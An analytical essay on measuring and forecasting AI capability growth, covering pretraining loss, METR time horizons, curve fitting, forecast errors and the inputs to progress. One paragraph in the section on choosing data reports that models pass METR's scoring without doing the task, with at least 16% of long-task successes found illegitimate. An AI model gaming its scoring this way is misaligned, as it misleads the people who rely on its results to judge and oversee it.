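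The fourth record, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual programming tasks on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. But the result is consistent with the acceleration in the other records being limited to skills such as programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, which makes the skills easy to train with reinforcement learning. Progress on skills without such answers may not have accelerated at all.

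The frontier also combines several companies' records. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still growing in late 2026, compares the companies separately and argues that the 2024 break was OpenAI's alone. OpenAI sped up, overtook the others and for a while was the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too and they overtook OpenAI's.

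Epoch AI's scores broadly support this. Each yearly rate in the table is the gain between two models divided by the time between their releases.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), 126.2 | GPT-4o (May 2024), 128.8 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), 161.7 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023), 119.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), 146.9 | 12 |
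| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), 146.9 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), 162.5 | 22 |

OpenAI's first rate is so low partly because the period starts just after the big step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The twofold change that nostalgebraist estimated is more reasonable for OpenAI's whole record. Anthropic's best score also rose unevenly in its first period, at 17 points a year between June 2024 and February 2025 and at half that rate for the next seven months, so it is hard to say exactly when the break came.

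nostalgebraist attributes the break in Anthropic's trend to the company adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Many people instead attribute it to AI agents that help with AI research. If agents had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has doubled its pace only once.

METR examined a version of the index for Anthropic's models that includes unreleased ones, and found that their pace of improvement had roughly doubled. dprkay redrew the graph with other trend lines. The points fit a doubling of the slope without a jump about as well as they fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The error bars are so wide that the apparent acceleration might even be noise.

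If the whole industry had sped up in 2024, a law could treat the change as a response to some shared condition. But if each company speeds up when it adopts a new method, the industry's trend depends on which company is ahead and which method it has just adopted, much as Kurzweil's exponential depends on new technologies arriving on schedule.

### How pretraining loss works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. This stage is pretraining, and its product is a base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and repeats this for every token in the test text:

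log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that all developers track this number. Pachocki argues that modern AI's techniques for particular skills mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one source, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compressing a text amounts to predicting it, because a program can save space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. Better prediction therefore allows more compression. Predicting well eventually takes something like understanding.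 For example, working out what a piece of computer code is for makes it easier to guess how the code ends.

The test text must not have been in the training data, or the model could score well from memory. OpenAI uses its own private codebase as the test text. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, records their joke that a model "is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

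The table gives the levels that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) takes from Pachocki's article. The third column converts them into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the right tokens, and the fourth into the space a compressor would need.

| Level | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
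| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

The differences look small compared with their effects. The typical probability rose by seven percentage points between GPT-4 and the model that made mathematical discoveries. Researchers can predict a model's loss quite accurately from its size and training, but they can't predict what the model will be able to do at that loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

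### The break of 2026

Pachocki's article included the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses. The lines fit best when they met in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and one year at the second.

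The fit estimates two slopes, a level and a date from only about a dozen points, and other fits put the acceleration anywhere between fourfold and tenfold. The loss also didn't fall steadily during the slow period. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than the first line falls in three years, and then hardly changed for the rest of that period. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement that began with GPT-5.3.

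One explanation is that the test exaggerates the change. Ord thinks the shape of the graph may be an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on computer code and has emphasised code more in training its recent models. Similarly, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to use loss on a fixed text in their experiments because it can't fairly compare models trained on different data. OpenAI also admits that its test text is small.

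With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may also distort the comparison. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 250 tokens is 225, or 0.90 per token. If new software divides the same passage into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some progress, and the break of 2026 would then be smaller than it looks.

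The worry about code is probably not decisive. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of freely downloadable models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. After correction for differences in tokens, the three losses rose and fell closely together. But the models all came out between January 2025 and July 2026, so the test does not extend back to GPT-4.

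Others accept the break and explain it by OpenAI's own history. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, just after the bend in METR's graph, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's explanation, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed Spud by five or six months, which is long enough for a larger training run. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without claiming to have proved it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

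GPT-4.5 fits this account. OpenAI released this unusually large model in February 2025, and according to Don't Worry About the Vase, its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. So OpenAI could already reach a similar loss in early 2025 with a large enough model, and a line through its best base models would bend less sharply. If gw is right, the fast decline will last only until the backlog is gone, and it would be a poor basis for a law because it reflects one company catching up with its own earlier trend.

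The most dramatic possibility is that pretraining research has sped up, perhaps with help from AI. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of training compute cuts the loss by less than the one before, so Cotra and Denain would have expected the decline to slow. After a lasting change of this size, no law with a constant rate would still hold. If this explanation is right, other companies' losses should soon fall just as fast.

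### Models with the same loss and different scores

Anthropic's data are a first check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different test texts, so their loss levels aren't comparable, but the contrast between the curves is roughly what gw's account predicts.

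Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he disputes Pachocki's proposal to use it as a limit. Pachocki wants each developer to stop at agreed loss levels until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a milestone. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased scores on the ECI and other measures but barely changed the loss. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason step by step similarly does not lower its perplexity.

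The clearest cases of disagreement are pairs of OpenAI models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model. The two had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's table gives slightly different scores for these models. It also lists scores for two other pairs that the blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes as close in loss.

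| Models with similar loss | Scores on the ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 129 and 147 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 138 and 159 | 21 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 126 and 153 | 27 |

The last gap is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anyone who followed only OpenAI's pretraining loss from 2023 to the end of 2025 would have concluded that its models had stopped improving, although the ECI rose fastest in those years.

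Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss by predicting the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from each model's release date and the loss of its base model. When two models have the same loss but were released a year apart, the later one scores 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the improvement came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models.

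Loss could also become less informative if limits depend on it. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in text. Developers might find subtler ways to keep loss high without making a model less capable.

### Why the ECI shows no break in 2026

Pretraining loss was nearly flat in 2024, when the ECI sped up, and fell sharply in 2026, while the ECI kept rising at the same pace. Kinniment and colleagues used METR's own capability index, the MCI, in their November report. According to METR, neither the MCI nor the ECI has a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss.

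It is tempting to blame the units. Whether steady progress looks linear or exponential does depend on the scale, but an abrupt break is different. If a capability score I depended only on the loss L, through some smooth rule f, its speed would be

dI/dt = f′(L) × dL/dt

where f′(L) is the change in the score for a small change in loss. The loss is the same just before the break as just after it, so f′(L) is the same too. A sevenfold change in the speed of L is then a sevenfold change in the speed of I, whatever the rule. Rescaling can bend a curve gradually, but it can't remove a corner. Either the break is much smaller than it appears or the index depends on something besides loss.

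The ECI scores are compatible with a doubling of the earlier pace, but not with anything close to a sevenfold increase. Between GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June, the best score rose by 6.3 points. It would have risen by 4.8 points at the earlier pace of 14 points a year, by 9.5 at twice that pace, and by 34 at seven times that pace. Each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. If pretraining gains take time to show up, as developers learn to build on stronger base models, the ECI trend should steepen during 2027.

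gw's delayed scaling explains why OpenAI's loss fell so suddenly, but not why the index missed it. If better base models had simply been added to continuing gains from reinforcement learning, the index should have sped up.

On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, offered a tentative answer in a research note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they finish a task. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. The ECI and the MCI both let models write as much as is useful, so they reflect both kinds of progress, while loss reflects only progress in predicting text.

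In an invented example, OpenAI's models gain 14 points on the index in 2025, 1 from better prediction and 13 from better use of output. If each contributed 7 points in 2026, the total would still be 14 and the index would have no break, even though the contribution from better prediction had grown sevenfold.

The explanation is weakest where it requires the second contribution to fall by almost half just as the first rises. That coincidence would be less strange in a company than in nature, because a company may move researchers and computing power from one kind of training to the other. Two older results favour the explanation. WeirdML, which limits a model to five attempts, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, and time horizons doubled more slowly when researchers tested models without written reasoning in June 2026.

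METR could test the idea by running OpenAI's models from GPT-4 onward with a strict cap on the length of their output. If the idea is right, scores with the cap should barely move from 2023 to 2025 and then climb steeply in 2026, as the loss record suggests, while scores without it should follow the ECI. If both predictions held, a law of growing capability would have to cover two quantities, each with its own rate and conditions, and the ECI would have risen in a straight line since 2024 because gains in one made up for slow progress in the other.

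## Fitting and extending the curve

If growth in AI capability stays steady only because one kind of progress takes over when another slows, it will stop when no other kind is left to take over. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizons might be close to that point. They aimed to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, and didn't claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own. Their paper shows how two curves can fit the same past data but predict different futures.

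### An S-curve through METR's data

In its first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR fitted an exponential curve to the data and extended it to forecast that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a logistic curve to the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so if the curve is right, growth had already been slowing for eight months when they wrote.

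They do not state the curve's ceiling, but it can be roughly estimated from METR's figures. The record-setting models released just before and after the curve's midpoint had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so the ceiling here is about three and a half hours.

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

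The total squared error in raw minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, because only they have long horizons. The S-curve puts GPT-4 at less than half a minute, when METR's estimate was 5.4 minutes. That is wrong by a factor of more than ten, but it adds less than 30 to the total. For Grok 4, the curve gives about 122 minutes instead of 109, which is only 12% off but adds about 170. An S-curve can therefore get every early model badly wrong and still have a small total error, as long as it passes close to the last few.

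METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a factor-of-two error counts the same for a one-minute task as for a three-hour one. On that scale the exponential accounts for 98% of the variation. Logarithms are better for testing a claim about doubling times. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison of errors is unfair, because they fitted the S-curve to minimise the same kind of error they reported. They also tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

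Later measurements are a fairer test. The table's S-curve column is a rough reconstruction from the midpoint and METR's estimates. The exponential starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months.

| Date | S-curve | Exponential | Best measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 3.0 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
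| November 2026 | 3.5 hours | 7.2 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

By November, the S-curve was too low by a factor of about eight and the exponential by a factor of about four. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which is above the S-curve's ceiling. METR had added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but that model's interval was wide enough to include their curve.

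### Why early S-curves flatten too soon

This kind of failure is common. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that S-curves fitted too early tend to put the midpoint near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Ge and colleagues' midpoint came five months before their last data point, and their ceiling was only about a fifth higher than that data point.

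Forecasts of world oil production have failed in this way for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted a global peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. In July 2020 researchers fitted an S-curve to the COVID-19 pandemic and predicted a total of 14 million infections worldwide. By the following year there had been at least ten times as many.

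More precise measurements may not help to estimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe a quantity that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows. Infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would fit a ceiling of 10 as well as a ceiling of 10 million. Outside knowledge does help, such as the fact that an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. Without such knowledge, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound. On that reading, Ge and colleagues found that time horizons would reach at least three and a half hours.

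METR rejects logistic fits partly because tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. It also points out that growth has shown no sign of slowing, but this is weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

### Multiplying S-curves together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components, the base model and the reasoning that developers add by further training:

time horizon = a × base × (1 + c × reasoning)

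Here *a* and *c* are constants, and the base and reasoning components each follow an S-curve. The fit puts the midpoint of the base curve at 21 November 2024 and projects the midpoint of the reasoning curve for 6 June 2026. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. On this account, base models drove growth at first, and reasoning sustained it when base models stalled.

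To support the idea, they proved a theorem about a simplified case in which *k* S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints multiply one another:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

The symbol σ stands for a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time and α is the gap between midpoints. Before the first midpoint the product grows about as fast as e^(kx), an ordinary exponential. It keeps growing until about the last midpoint, and after that it can never rise by more than a factor of four. In between, it is roughly

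f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

This formula describes growth that keeps slowing. If three components would each double every year on their own, together they double every four months. When the first levels off, the doubling time lengthens to six months. When the second does, it lengthens to a year, and when the third does, growth stops. Ge and colleagues say that progress continues exponentially until the last midpoint, but that the growth rate falls along the way. On a logarithmic chart the line would bend downwards well before growth stops, whereas METR's line has bent upwards since 2023.

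The two-component model is a bigger problem for extrapolation, because reasoning contributes nothing until developers invent it. A series of such inventions produces a staircase on a logarithmic chart. If the steps are of similar size and arrive regularly, the staircase follows a straight line, and the last step looks no different in the data from the ones before it.

The curves were predicted to diverge in July 2026, but this turned out to be a poor test. Both projections put the time horizon at roughly five hours by then, and Opus 4.6 had probably passed that level in February. The claim about base models has had a mixed record. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and late 2025, but it began to fall quickly in early 2026. Either base models had not reached their ceiling or a new S-curve had begun. Ge and colleagues accept that curve fitting cannot show whether another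 breakthrough will come, and that this is a question for people who know the field.

### Sixty years of particle accelerators

Particle accelerators, which raise particles to high energies and smash them into a target or each other, improved in this stepwise way for decades. *Big and Small* (Ekers 2010) describes the Livingston curve, a chart of accelerator energy from 1930 onwards. Each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a limit, and physicists then switched to a new type.

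The cyclotron, for example, pushes particles around in time with an alternating voltage. Close to the speed of light, the particles become harder to accelerate and fall out of step with the voltage. Designers solved this with the synchrotron, which adjusts its magnets and voltage as the particles speed up. A line through the best machines of each period rose by a factor of ten billion in 60 years, which is about 47% a year, or a doubling every 1.8 years. No single type of machine sustained this growth.

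Growth fell behind the curve after about 1990. By the late 1980s the Tevatron near Chicago was producing collisions at 1.8 trillion electronvolts (TeV). The United States began building a successor designed for 40 TeV, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after its estimated cost rose above $10 billion. The current record is 13.6 TeV, which the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached in 2022.

The usual version of the chart converts these figures into the energy that a single beam would need to have the same effect on a stationary target. That energy rises with the square of the collision energy, so the improvement since the Tevatron is 57-fold by this measure. Doubling every two years would have achieved this in about 12 years, but it took about 35.

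Physicists still knew how to build more powerful machines, since a ring's energy depends on its size and the strength of its magnets, but governments would not pay for larger rings. Ekers notes that scientists had escaped earlier limits on resources by moving from individual laboratories to institutes, then to national facilities, then to international ones. The Large Hadron Collider is already international, so there is no larger sponsor.

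Nobody could have predicted this ending from the energy chart, because energies were still rising at the expected rate in the 1980s. A chart of construction costs would have given a much better warning.

### How errors grow with distance

Fitted curves often come without any estimate of how wrong they are likely to be. Farmer and Lafond worked this out for a simple version of Moore's law in which the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

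y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, every later change starts from the higher level. In the more common method of fitting a straight line, the cost returns to the line after a bad year.

The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is then

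K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from small errors in the estimated drift, which matter more in longer forecasts. More data reduce this second error but not the first. The second error is larger once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. The fraction in front corrects for also having to estimate the size of the shocks.

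In Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, the cost of transistors has a drift of −0.50, which is a fall of 39% a year, and shocks of 0.24. The table gives the forecast fall in cost and the factor by which the forecast would typically be wrong.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error with 37 yearly changes | Typical error with 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 |
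| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.9 | 30 |

For a forecast ten years ahead based on 37 yearly changes, the last bracket is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7 and the fraction is 36/34. Multiplying these by 0.24² gives 0.77, whose square root is 0.88, so the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of e^0.88 = 2.4. With only five yearly changes, the factor is more than six. Even so, the forecaster could be confident that transistors would become much cheaper.

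Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies from past dates, using only earlier data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The method described the actual forecast errors well, especially when they allowed part of one year's shock to carry over into the next. Technologies that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks, which makes their trends harder to extend.

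METR's original trend covered six yearly changes, from 2019 to 2025. For a forecast 20 months ahead, the formula gives a typical error of about 1.9 times K on the logarithmic scale. The exponential was off by a factor of four in November 2026, which would be an ordinary error if K were about 0.7. DNA sequencing has a K of 0.83 in Farmer and Lafond's data. The miss alone does not prove that growth sped up, but it probably did, because METR's points had stayed closer to their line than would be expected with a K of 0.7.

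### Choosing the data

The formula treats yearly changes as nearly independent, but data on AI models are much less independent, so the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used provide much less information than 15 separate experiments would. Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, and nine came out within the 18 months before December 2025. The list includes two versions each of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. METR also scored all the models on largely the same tasks, so an error in timing one eight-hour task would distort the estimates for several recent models at once.

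The choice of first year for the fit matters even more. Changing it more than halves the doubling time, while ErnestScribbler found that corrections to METR's human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. In January 2026, METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5.3 hours on its revised tasks. Extending the curve from that point with each of the three doubling times METR reported gives very different forecasts for November 2026.

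| First year of the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 89 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, which is between the first two forecasts. In January a forecaster could have defended any of these starting dates, because the record since 2019 is the longest, the estimates from 2023 onwards all use the revised tasks, and reasoning models arrived in 2024.

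Using only record-setting models creates an upward bias, because a record can come from a lucky measurement. Suppose two models have equal ability and measurements are typically off by 30%. The higher of the two results will be about 16% too high on average. With ten such models, the highest result will be about 50% too high on average. The record therefore rises by nearly 30% as the number of models grows from two to ten, even if none of them is any better. This is about a third of a doubling, too little to explain much of METR's trend but enough to distort a doubling time estimated over a single year. METR also warns that the series isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and it lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon.

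Researchers also choose which trends to study. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but an investor in the 1950s did not know that solar panels would get cheaper and nuclear power would not. Ekers draws what he calls a rather simplified conclusion from the history of science, that any field without exponential growth has died out, so all active fields must still be growing exponentially. If that is right, looking only at active fields would make exponential growth seem universal.

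Solved benchmarks cause errors in either direction. A percentage score flattens as it approaches 100%, producing an S-curve even if the models keep improving at the same speed. Time horizons have no such maximum, but their estimates become very uncertain once a model can do nearly all the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

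Developers want high scores, and a model trained to get them may learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a METR finding that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. METR's reviewers correct the cases they find. If undetected cases made up 16% of the counted successes at every task length, a measured success rate of 50% would really be 42%. On a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, a 12-hour time horizon would shrink to about 8 hours. A constant rate of cheating would leave the doubling time unchanged, but a rising rate would make growth look faster than it is.

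### How the forecasts have fared

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. At the time, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 to the end of the year gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this estimate to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace continued, and assigned a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40.

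Five weeks later METR published its estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The rise from 5 hours to 12 was more than half of the doublings needed to reach 24, with ten months of the year left. In March Cotra abandoned the forecast and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. That would have required a doubling every 3.3 months.

November's result of up to 27 hours was close to the first forecast and far below the second, although METR used new tasks and tested only public models. The episode shows how much one noisy measurement can move a forecast, since a forecast that starts from the latest point carries that point's error into every later year. Cotra did caution against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

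Forecasters have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for eight-hour horizons by August 2025 fairly compelling, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. Over the following year, most errors were underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events), as well as from surveys, company leaders and Todd's own writing.

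| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
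| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

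Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd set many forecasts between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also read percentage scores as if they rose in a straight line. If a test score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line puts it at 6% the next year, but an exponential trend puts it at 8%, and at 16% the year after.

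These results favour people who extended the recent trend over those who expected it to slow. They amount to less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because better models raise test scores, time horizons and revenue together. They also cover only eighteen months, during which growth sped up, so they give little evidence of how well the same method would do when growth slows. By 1990, extending the Livingston curve had worked for sixty years, but growth in accelerator energy then slowed.

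Even enthusiastic forecasters have changed their dates quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, thought there was an even chance that before 2029 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November he and his co-authors all expected this in 2027. They were reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, which they called very unexpected. nostalgebraist instead attributes the doubling to Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning, which would give much less reason to expect further acceleration.

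The trend has survived a real test, because time horizons kept growing exponentially in data that became available after METR first fitted its curve. But no one had fixed the rate beforehand. The rate estimated in March 2025 was too slow, and by January 2026 METR's own figures were consistent with a time horizon of anywhere from 19 to 89 hours for November. That range is useful for planning, but it is so wide that the forecast would be hard to get wrong. A law of growth would have to specify in advance which doubling time to expect and what would change it.

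## What drives the growth, and whether it can continue

The doubling time of AI capability depends on how fast developers add computing power, improve their algorithms and data, and hire researchers. Anyone who knew how much each of these contributed could predict how the trend would change if one of them slowed, which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper accepted. Researchers have rough estimates of the contributions. But AI models now do part of the research on new models, so capability now contributes to its own growth.

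### Why steady progress needs multiplying inputs

When developers train models of many sizes, they find that pretraining loss falls as a power of training compute. This relationship is called a scaling law:

L = a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants. Early measurements on language models put b at about 0.05. With that value, doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Later versions of the formula add a minimum loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

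Loss therefore falls by a steady percentage each year only if compute keeps multiplying. Researchers usually assume that each tenfold increase in compute likewise adds a fixed number of points to a capability index. Since a steady gain on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, the exponential trend in METR's data depends on inputs that also grow exponentially.

### Dividing the credit

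Developers can use more compute, or find algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Researchers multiply the two to get what they call effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure efficiency by holding performance fixed and seeing how much less compute developers need to reach it. If last year's model took 100 units of compute and an equally good one takes 25 this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. Better data usually counts as part of this gain. For example, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) classes methods of obtaining good data as software, along with model designs and training methods. This makes it hard to estimate a separate growth rate for data, although Patel and Han argue that better data accounts for most of the recent progress in pretraining.

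*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates for the other inputs. The table also includes the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues derived from their capability index.

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | Leading models up to 2024 |
| Efficiency of training | 2.7-fold | 231 language models, 2012–2023 |
| Efficiency of training | 6-fold | Compute needed for a fixed score on Ho and colleagues' index |
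| Efficiency of running a model | 3.2-fold | Prices of open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware |
| Research labour | 2.3-fold | OpenAI's total staff since late 2022 |

Labour contributes mainly by producing better algorithms, so adding it to the other inputs would count the same progress twice. Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply each other, so each one's share of the growth is proportional to the logarithm of its annual growth factor. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms improve about 3.6-fold a year. The logarithm is 1.27 for this figure and 1.50 for the 4.5-fold growth in compute, so algorithms account for 1.27/2.77, or 46%, of the total. Given the uncertainty in the 3.6 alone, their share could be anywhere from 31% to 71%.

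The division between compute and algorithms is also partly artificial, because some algorithms help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without specific innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. Most of those innovations would have helped very little if developers had never built larger models, so the gain could count as progress in compute, in algorithms or in both.

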